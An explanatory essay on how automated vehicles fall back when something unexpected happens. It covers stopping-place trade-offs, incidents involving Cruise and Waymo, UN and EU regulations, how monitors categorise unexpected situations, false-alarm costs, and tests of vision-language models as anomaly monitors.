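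The simplest stop is in the vehicle's own lane. Regulation 157 normally limits the braking in an MRM to 4 m/s², about half of what tyres can provide on dry asphalt, to give drivers behind more time to respond. From 130 km/h, the time and distance to standstill are

t = v/a = 36.1/4 = 9.0 seconds and d = v²/(2a) = 36.1²/(2 · 4) = 163 metres.

A stop on the shoulder adds at least one lane change. The table assumes that the car starts in the right-hand lane, takes 2.8 seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways and then brakes. For a stop beyond the motorway, it assumes an exit 5 kilometres ahead and a speed of 60 km/h.

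| Where the car stops | Time | Distance | What the car needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own lane | 9 s | 163 m | Brakes, and steering that can follow the lane |
| On the shoulder | 12 s | 266 m | Also a free shoulder and reliable detection to the side |
| Beyond the next exit | 5 min | 5 km | Almost the whole driving system, at reduced speed |

To reach a safer stopping place, the car usually has to drive for longer with a system that has just raised an alarm. Five minutes at 60 km/h may be reasonable if the alarm concerns a lost rear sensor, but would be reckless if the car can no longer locate its lane.

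An in-lane stop moves much of the danger to other drivers. Suppose the automated car has stopped just past a bend, and a driver approaching at 130 km/h first sees it from 100 metres away. If the driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s², they need 129 metres to stop and would hit the automated car at about 73 km/h. Hazard lights would help only if the driver could see them from more than 100 metres away.

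Stopping does not remove the danger from a wrong-way driver either. The automated car would need about 490 metres of warning to stop before the two cars meet, and it would then be standing in the other car's path.

### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then started again to pull over to the side of the road and dragged the woman, trapped underneath, for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before it stopped again.

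Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the lane after a minor side impact is often sensible because it protects the occupants and lets traffic pass. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed it so that the cars would stay stopped after similar collisions.

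The manoeuvre moved the taxi from a traffic lane towards a place that is normally safer, as an MRM is supposed to do. But staying at the first stop would have been less dangerous. The software could not determine this because the choice between staying and moving depended on detecting the woman, and it had lost track of her.

A car that never moved after a collision could also cause harm, for example on a railway crossing or beside a fire. Draft guidance on the new UN regulation therefore includes an exception. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a 2026 proposal covers vehicles without a fallback user that have been in a collision. If such a vehicle needs to be moved before anyone can verify that its automated driving system still works, a suitable user may take control, or a police officer or similar official may drive it.

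### Why vehicles stop, and when they may leave

Kröger and Brettin observe that most publications on MRMs do not cover what happens after the vehicle has stopped. They collected 27 possible reasons for an MRM in private cars and sorted them into three groups, but they do not claim that the list is complete.

| Group | Number of reasons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driving failure within the operational design domain (ODD) | 17 | Hardware fault, lost radio connection, flash ice, objects on the road, other drivers breaking traffic rules |
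| Reaching or exceeding the ODD limits | 4 | Leaving the ODD without a driver taking over, no reliable sensor information |
| Unexpected or unconsidered by design | 6 | Foreseeable hazards that nobody considered, combinations of events beyond imagination |

Kröger and Brettin took the first two groups from existing literature and added the third themselves. Besides the two examples in the table, the third group includes temporary rules imposed from outside, hazards that exceed the values the engineers assumed, changed conditions that no update accounts for, and incorrect behaviour by the occupants. They justify the group partly because careless occupants are neither a technical failure nor an ODD limit.

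The group is broader than novelty in the DLR team's sense. If engineers planned for 30 centimetres of floodwater and the road has 50, they considered the hazard but underestimated the depth. The boundaries between the groups are also loose. Violent interventions by occupants appear under driving failure, but incorrect behaviour by occupants appears under unconsidered reasons. Poor road markings are in the first group and incorrect markings in the second. The wrong-way driver belongs in the first group, as a breach of traffic rules by another road user.

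The list is more useful for deciding what happens after the stop. A vehicle that stopped for heavy rain may continue when the rain has passed, unless the operator expects more rain right away. Flash ice may still cover the road when the vehicle is ready to leave, so the operator has to plan for it. If part of the power supply has failed, waiting will not fix it, and the operator has to decide whether the vehicle can "limp" to a safer place at reduced performance or needs a tow truck.

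Where a vehicle has stopped matters as much as why it stopped. Kröger and Brettin give an immediate check the highest priority when a vehicle has stopped in a motorway lane, because the surrounding traffic is fast. On a motorway shoulder, rejoining fast traffic may be more dangerous than staying, even for a fully working vehicle. In towns, the differences in speed are smaller and other drivers are more used to stopped cars, so the operator usually has more time.

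Moving a stranded vehicle is risky because the operator may lose the connection halfway, the damaged vehicle may swerve into another lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. Operators can therefore face a choice between two unacceptable risks, moving the vehicle or leaving it where it is. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing some of these dilemmas by restricting the ODD to roads where an MRM can end in an acceptable place. This could exclude a motorway tunnel without a shoulder, even if the car could normally drive through it without trouble.

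Two sessions with up to eight experts produced "scenario trees" for five of the 27 reasons, to work out what an operator would have to decide. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at each yes-or-no question. In most cases the vehicle could safely start a minimum risk manoeuvre and reach standstill. Many branches ended with a temporary return to the road, sometimes with a partly defective system, and in some the vehicle would have carried on in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees show which decisions can arise but not how often they would.

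The requirements for leaving standstill differ. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Kröger and Brettin report that it allows such a vehicle to leave standstill only after the system's self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on MRMs, always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. Under German rules, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres the system proposes and must suggest another if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, if the system cannot drive away by itself, only a driver on site may move the car.

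A self-check can confirm that a camera or a power supply works again. It is much weaker evidence that the problem is over when the vehicle stopped because of traffic its developers did not foresee, since they cannot have written a test for whether that situation has ended.

### The rules on fallback

The new UN regulation introduces the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state that many standards call a minimal risk condition. The older term can suggest that the vehicle has reached the lowest risk possible, but Kröger and Brettin stress that the state isn't necessarily safe. "Mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been.

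According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the drafters expect a vehicle in this condition to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The regulation determines when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. In September 2026, Canada proposed naming a lane, a shoulder and a parking space as examples of resting positions, and requiring the system to select one instead of merely trying to stop. The United Kingdom still listed the definition of the condition, the assessment of its risk and the vehicle's duties afterwards as open questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

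This openness follows from the design of the regulation. In a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the regulation relies less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles on the road, and a "safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. A manufacturer can therefore choose different stopping places for different faults, but must convince the approval authority that the choice is sound.

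| Rule | Status in early October 2026 | What it requires for fallback |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, lane-keeping systems | In force | At least 10 seconds for the driver before an MRM, except after severe failures |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | In force | Confirmation that the cause has gone before the vehicle leaves standstill |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | Adopted by the UN forum, not in force | A mitigated risk condition when necessary, with no fixed process or stopping place |
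| Global Technical Regulation 26, the parallel text | Takes effect through national law | Largely the same approach |
| ISO 23793-1, minimum risk manoeuvres | Published standard | Human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation |

The forum adopted Regulation 185 on 24 June 2026, but the regulation cannot take effect before the United Nations' period for objections ends, around the end of January 2027. UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both reported that it would enter into force in about a month, which is too early. If too few countries object to block the regulation, it enters into force on the day it counts as adopted.

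The parallel global regulation exists because some countries, including the United States, do not use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country is expected to start incorporating the text into its own rules, and that a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The fallback provisions will bind American manufacturers only if the US regulator turns them into a national rule.

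The new regulation also leaves a gap in what developers and authorities will learn from real stops. Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. But they don't have to report a vehicle that reaches this condition in an unsafe place, as the engineering association SAE pointed out in an April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place either. In July, the drafters left the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision for the next phase of their work. Until they settle it, a car that stops just past a blind bend without a crash may count as a successful fallback.

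## Whether the category should decide the response

The new UN regulation lets manufacturers choose the fallback. The DLR group's 2026 abstract includes an algorithm that bases the response on the kind of unexpectedness the vehicle has detected.

### The algorithm line by line

The logic fits in five lines, where "nominal" means not anomalous:

1. Check whether the traffic situation matches an entry in the catalogue.
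2. If it does, check whether it is also nominal, plausible and in-distribution.
3. If it passes all three of these checks, explain the driving behaviour and continue.
4. If it fails any of them, hand over control and give the reason.
5. If the situation matches no entry, hand over control and record it.

The table traces three situations through these lines.

| Situation | In the catalogue? | Other checks | Result |
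|---|---|---|---|
| A slower lorry ahead and a free lane on the left | Yes | Passes all three | The car explains that it is about to overtake, and overtakes |
| A wrong-way driver, which experts have described | Yes | Anomalous, and also OOD if no recording contains one | The car hands over control and gives these reasons |
| A police officer waving cars through a red light, which nobody has described | No | Not reported | The car hands over control and records the scene |

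In the 2025 monitor by Saxena and colleagues, recording continues until the next "known" result. If the same rule applied here and a person took over, the recording would also show how that person dealt with the officer, which would help the experts who later write the missing entry.

The algorithm has no step for choosing between a human takeover and an MRM. In the case of the wrong-way driver, this is the most important decision, because there may be only about four seconds left and many drivers need longer to take over. A working version would need a rule based on the time left, whether anyone in the car can drive, and where the car could stop.

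For a novel situation, the algorithm also doesn't report which other checks failed. Suppose the object list shows one lorry driving through another, a case nobody has described. The car hands over and records, exactly as it does for the police officer. But the lorries are probably a perception error and the officer is probably real, and whoever takes over would benefit from knowing this. Developers could fix this by running all four checks every time and attaching every result to the alarm. The aircraft landing system of Dario and colleagues has a similar limitation. Its monitors run one after another, so an image that the first rejects never reaches the last, which looks for errors by the model.

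The category also has little effect on how the car moves. Under the DLR group's claims about overlaps, nine combinations of the four categories are possible, of which one leads to driving on and the other eight to a hand-over. A car with a single alarm for "something unexpected" would therefore move in the same way. The categories change only the reason the car gives and whether it makes a recording.

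### Four premises

A stronger proposal would let the category choose between different responses. The argument for it needs four premises:

1. The categories point to different faults. Novelty points to a gap in the developers' foresight, OOD to the limits of a model's competence, an anomaly to other people's conduct, and an implausible reading to faulty perception.
2. Different faults favour different responses.
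3. Monitors can tell the categories apart while there is still time to respond.
4. The benefit of separate monitors outweighs the cost of their additional alarms.

If any of these is false, a single alarm would probably serve the vehicle just as well.

### Which fault a category points to

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* claims that a single measure based on the training distribution unifies the existing lists of corner cases. One measure is simpler than separate categories, and engineers don't have to argue about where one category ends and the next begins.

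However, a single measure does little to help developers correct the problem. If an officer's gesture is missing from the catalogue, developers need to add an entry and probably a new driving rule. If a camera is misaligned, they need to recalibrate it. More training data would solve neither problem. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers have a plan for responding to alerts that includes both immediate actions and later corrections. The category is likely to be more useful for the corrections, because engineers have days to investigate instead of seconds.

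The objection that one fault can trigger all four monitors is harder to answer. Suppose a car is driving normally 40 metres ahead, and a tracking error places it only 10 metres ahead for a single frame. The catalogue may have no entry for a car that close, which would make the situation novel. The distance breaks the safe-distance rule, so the other driver's behaviour appears anomalous. A monitor that measures forecast errors reports unfamiliar traffic, because the forecast is wrong by 30 metres. The reading is also implausible, because no car can move 30 metres backwards in a tenth of a second.

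Only the last of these verdicts identifies the real fault. The others are false because they rely on the same wrong position. The DLR algorithm checks the catalogue first, so it would report the situation as novel and not flag the reading as physically impossible. Checking plausibility first would be better, since the other three checks are meaningful only if the object list is roughly correct.

Even a plausibility check doesn't identify the fault with certainty, as the car on the transporter shows. The premise is therefore true only in the weaker sense that a category makes some faults more likely than others.

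Monitors also have to be designed to distinguish the causes of an alarm. Dario and colleagues point out that if a monitor reads a model's internal values, nobody can be sure whether an alarm comes from unfamiliar input or from the model misinterpreting familiar input. Their separate OOD and out-of-model-scope monitors are meant to avoid this confusion.

### From the fault to the response

Time and severity may matter more than the category in deciding the response, as in a collision near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, a student got out of the last car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between that car and the one in front. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo taxi travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but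 hit her. She reported minor injuries, and a remote assistance agent called the emergency services after the collision.

At that speed, a car covers more than 20 metres in the 2.7 seconds an average takeover requires. Once its brakes act at 7 m/s², it can stop in about 4 metres. Developers have certainly thought of pedestrians who run out from between cars, so her crossing was hardly novel. It was also physically possible. A monitor might have classified it as anomalous or as OOD, but in either case the right response was to brake immediately.

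Severity also matters, and none of the four categories implies it. For example, a wrong-way driver straight ahead requires an emergency response, but a tailgater in the next lane does not.

These cases show that the category alone cannot determine the response, but it may still be useful when the vehicle has more time. Kröger and Brettin describe the reasons for an MRM as decisive for what happens afterwards, and they may also be decisive for what happens before one. A car that has been waiting at a junction for half a minute can ask a remote assistant about an officer's gesture. The assistant is less able to help if the problem is a dirty camera, because they see the same obscured image.

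This dependence on the vehicle's sensors weakens the case for remote assistance in general, but it supports the premise that different faults need different responses. Remote assistance suits novel situations that the cameras show clearly, but is much less suitable when the images may be unreliable.

A remote person can also make the outcome worse. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading passengers. It prompted a remote assistance agent to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the agent answered "No". That answer led the car, which had been right to stop, to pass the bus illegally while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

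Other drivers had also passed the bus illegally, and The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that this prompted the car's question. If so, other people's anomalous behaviour made the car ask for advice about a decision it had already got right. A rule that hands over control whenever someone else breaks the law would produce more such cases. But the software was not reliable by itself either. Waymo had issued a recall in December, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year.

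A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) relies on the same perception that an implausible reading puts in doubt. This problem is more serious when more of that perception is in doubt.

If one camera shows a floating car while the lidar and radar agree about everything else, the automated vehicle can use those two sensors to reach the shoulder. If every object appears half a metre above the road, the estimate of the ground is probably wrong, and every distance based on it may be wrong too. A gentle stop in the lane is then safer than a lane change because it requires less information. A plausibility monitor should therefore report how many objects and sensors are affected, since "implausible" alone is not enough to choose between stopping on the shoulder and stopping in the lane.

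### Telling the categories apart in time

Diagnosis takes time that a vehicle may not have. *Vision-Language-Action Safety (2026)*, which covers models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, warns that a delay for diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. It describes a monitor that can signal OOD behaviour in less than 100 milliseconds, but failures to understand what a scene means require slower reasoning.

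Driving monitors also differ in speed. A catalogue check needs one time step, but Guo and Su's Mode-Aware CUSUM needed at least 11. At ten steps per second, 11 steps take 1.1 seconds, during which two oncoming cars, each travelling at 130 km/h, get about 80 metres closer. Finding out whether an implausible reading is real can take several seconds.

However, a vehicle can start with a mild response that suits most categories before the diagnosis is complete, then adjust it as more results arrive. If a car travelling at 100 km/h slows at 2 m/s² for three seconds, it reaches 78 km/h, and the distance it needs for an emergency stop at 7 m/s² falls from 55 to 34 metres. A false alarm delays the car by only a few seconds. This works for an officer at a junction or a slow-moving obstacle that is still far away, but not for the student in Santa Monica. The premise is therefore plausible when the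 vehicle has about ten seconds, and mostly false when it has fewer than three.

### The cost of four alarms

Four monitors also produce more false alarms than one. Suppose each monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours of driving, independently of the others, and every alarm stops the car. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would then have 100 unnecessary stops a day with one monitor per car, and about 400 with four. Each car would stop unnecessarily every 25 hours of driving on average, instead of every 100.

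The three additional monitors have to prevent enough harm to justify the 300 extra stops a day. If one unnecessary stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, the extra stops cause 0.03 crashes a day, or about 11 a year, so the additional monitors would have to prevent more than 11 equally serious crashes a year that the first monitor would have missed. Nobody can make this comparison with real figures yet, because nobody has implemented the four-way classification.

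The total would be lower if the false alarms coincided, as they might when all four monitors use the same object list. If they always coincided, the fleet would be back to 100 stops. But developers cannot use monitors that always raise alarms together to tell the categories apart, so they cannot have both the full diagnostic benefit and the lower number of stops.

One false alarm per 100 hours is also optimistic. The more favourable estimate for Mode-Aware CUSUM is one every 18 minutes, which would mean about 33,000 stops a day for the same fleet.

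Correct alarms would cause even more trouble because ordinary drivers often break traffic rules. If each automated car detected just one violation every ten minutes, the fleet would hand over control 60,000 times a day, even with no false alarms. Nobody would use such a system, and drivers who received so many pointless takeover requests might stop taking them seriously.

The DLR algorithm has this problem if its norm is the whole of traffic law, because even a familiar behaviour such as tailgating then fails the check for nominal behaviour. The system would be usable if only rare and dangerous breaches counted as departures from the norm, but "anomalous" would then partly mean "dangerous", and the group's definition of the term does not include danger.

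Developers could instead give the categories different responses. A novelty alarm might only start a recording, and an anomaly alarm might only make the planner leave more room. If only OOD and implausibility alarms could stop the car, unnecessary stops would fall from 400 to 200 a day, and the 60,000 hand-overs for traffic violations would disappear. Using milder responses than a stop for most alarms would also make it easier to justify having four monitors, which is hard when they all trigger the same response, as they do in the published algorithm.

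### An illustrative decision table

The table below illustrates such a policy. Its entries follow from the arguments above, and nobody has tested them. It covers cases where only one category applies at a time, the event is in or near the car's path, and the car has both a person who can drive and a connection to remote assistance. The time is how long the car has before it reaches the possible conflict.

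| Category | Less than 3 seconds | About 10 seconds | A minute or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Use normal collision avoidance and record, because a missing catalogue entry doesn't make the forecast wrong | Slow down and alert the driver, who may understand what the developers overlooked | Wait and ask a remote assistant, because there is time to interpret a gesture or an unfamiliar layout |
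| OOD | Brake and avoid every place the other road user could reach, because the forecast may be wrong | Slow down and request a takeover, because a person may forecast better than the model | Choose another route or a good stopping place, because the model may stay unreliable in this traffic |
| Anomalous | Brake or steer according to the forecast, because illegal behaviour can still be predictable | Leave more room and explain why, because most violations require nothing more | Drive on, but leave the road if the danger is serious, such as a reported wrong-way driver |
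| Implausible | Brake hard only if a second sensor confirms an obstacle, and otherwise gently, because the reading may be an error | Slow down and compare the sensors, because a reading that persists in several of them is probably real | Run a self-check and, if it fails, make the simplest safe stop, because a remote person may see the same faulty images |

When the car has less than three seconds, most entries in the table involve braking, and a policy based only on collision risk would do almost as well. When it has a minute, the responses differ more between categories. A remote assistant is a good choice for a novel situation but a poor one for an implausible reading, and the car may not need to do anything about an anomaly.

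Several categories can apply at once, as may have happened with the towed pickup in Phoenix. With ten seconds left, all the relevant rows involve slowing down or leaving more room, so the car could do this before identifying which category matters most. If the rows conflict, it makes sense to settle plausibility first, for the same reason as in the tracking example. A driverless robotaxi would have to replace each takeover with remote assistance or a stop.

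The table has no dimension for severity, so an unfamiliar cyclist and an unfamiliar lorry receive the same treatment, although colliding with them would have very different consequences. Adding three severity levels would increase the table from 12 cells to 36, and developers would need evidence for each cell. Calculating the risk directly may then be simpler.

### Responding to collision risk alone

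A vehicle could ignore the categories and respond only to the estimated probability and severity of a collision. This policy covers a cyclist who swerves around a pothole, which fits none of the four categories, and it ignores harmless novelties. It also needs no hand-over for a tailgater in the next lane.

But the risk estimate depends on the object list and the forecast. In Phoenix, Waymo's software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. If it expected the pickup to leave the lane, the estimated risk of a collision would have been low until shortly before the impact. A policy based on risk alone works badly when the estimate is wrong, and the categories can help detect such errors.

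The two approaches can be combined. In an invented example, a car brakes if the probability of a collision exceeds 5%, and its forecast implies a probability of 1%. An OOD monitor then raises an alarm. The developers know from tests that forecasts are wrong half the time after such an alarm, and that the probability of a collision is 20% when they are wrong. The corrected estimate is

0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.105,

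or 10.5%, so the car brakes. On an empty road, a wrong forecast would hardly raise the risk, and the same alarm would have no effect on the car's speed. False alarms would therefore cause fewer stops than under a policy that stops the car at every alarm.

In this approach, the category changes the estimate of risk instead of selecting the response. To make that estimate, developers would have to measure how often forecasts are wrong after each kind of alarm, which is difficult because they have the least data on unfamiliar traffic.

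### Responding to predicted model error alone

A vehicle could instead follow the principle of Guérin and colleagues and respond only when one of its models is probably wrong, whether or not the traffic is familiar.

This policy fits well into a numerical safety argument. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give the example of software that recognises stop signs. It may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. The developers estimate that 0.05% of its uses will fall outside the conditions they tested, for instance because the car has crossed a border. In the worst case, the software fails every time there. The permitted failure rate under tested conditions is then

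(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15%. Only failures without a warning count. If a monitor warned of half the missed signs, the software could miss about 0.3% of them under tested conditions and still meet the target. This calculation treats every failure with a warning as harmless, which is true only if the warning comes early enough for a safe response.

Developers also have to decide how much predicted error should trigger an alarm. Dang and colleagues first tuned their thresholds with F1, a standard measure that balances missed errors against false alarms. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every input, which would keep a car from ever driving. They then tried ways to correct this. The failure shows that a common method can produce a useless threshold even when the monitor's score is informative.

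Better thresholds would not solve the case of the police officer. The perception software may report a person at the junction, and the prediction software may forecast that the person will stay there. Both outputs are correct, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the car waits at the red light because its driving rules contain no exception for officers. A catalogue can reveal a missing rule like this if its entries are narrow enough.

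### Letting a vision-language model judge the scene

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and outputs text. It is trained on a very wide range of images, so it might recognise a police officer directing traffic even if the car's developers never considered that situation. Researchers have tested such models as monitors, with mixed results.

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, looked for familiar objects in confusing arrangements, such as traffic lights carried on a lorry. Their full method asks a VLM to describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately, and then to judge the whole scene. Needing five queries per image limits its use in a moving car, so they used it to label thousands of photographs and trained a smaller model on them to answer in one step. The smaller model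 detected 90.8% of the anomalies in real driving images and was right in 93.8% of all cases.

Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, concentrated on speed. Their VLM runs beside the normal driving software and triggers a fallback when it classifies a scene as anomalous. Optimising the software cut the VLM's response time from about 25 seconds to about half a second on a powerful graphics processor.

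Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, asked whether the car's behaviour suited the scene. Their VLM uses a short video clip to predict whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, then compares this prediction with what the car did. For ships, *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a monitor that starts a fallback manoeuvre and continues it until a person takes control.

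| Monitor | Test material | Anomalies detected | Normal cases flagged | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, smaller model | Photographs of real traffic | 90.8% | About 3% | One query per image |
| Runwal and colleagues | Videos for practising the British hazard perception test | 77.3% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 235 artificial videos | 77.3% | 12% | Median of 47 s |
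| *Foundation models on the bridge* | A small set of ship images with artificial hazards | 100% | About 4% | 1–2 s |

The figure of about 3% is calculated from the published accuracy, assuming exactly half the test images were anomalous. The response time for Adejumo and colleagues' method comes from a slightly different version of it, in which one answer in ten took more than 110 seconds.

The false alarms are a serious problem for the fast monitor. Runwal and colleagues analysed a new piece of video every two seconds. At that rate, if 47% of ordinary driving triggered an alarm, the car would receive about 840 false alarms an hour. Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring five in a row would reduce the number to about 40 an hour and delay the response by eight seconds. The real reduction would probably be smaller,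 because the pieces of video overlap and an error in one is likely to recur in the next.

Runwal and colleagues set safety goals of at least 80% precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and at least 90% recall (the share of hazards detected). They report that the system meets the precision goal with 82.8%, but this figure comes from still photographs of road surfaces. Since 79% of the photographs showed damage, a monitor that flagged every one would have reached 79% precision. On video, the same compressed version of the model detected only 10.6% of hazards. The best version for video reached 37.8% precision and 77.3% recall, which meets neither goal. They conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer.

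Even at Brusnicki and colleagues' 3% false-alarm rate, a car that checked one image per second would raise more than 100 false alarms an hour. Anomalies are also far rarer on real roads than in a balanced test set, so most alarms would be false.

Adejumo and colleagues apply the label "anomaly" to the combination of scene and action. A stop sign printed on a billboard is unusual, but a car that drives past it has done nothing wrong, while one that brakes sharply for it has made a mistake. When a fire hose lies across the lane, the car should stop, and driving on would be a mistake. By this standard, a novel situation needs no special response if the car is already behaving sensibly.

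In the version with the published response times, the monitor detected 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are often more dangerous. It also assessed what the car had already done, but to prevent a mistake it would have to check the planned path. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 650 metres in 47 seconds.

A car that has already stopped for the police officer can wait that long, so a VLM could interpret the gesture without a catalogue entry or a remote assistant. But if the VLM mistook the officer's signal to stop for a signal to go, the car would drive through a red light, and none of these tests measured how often VLMs make that mistake.
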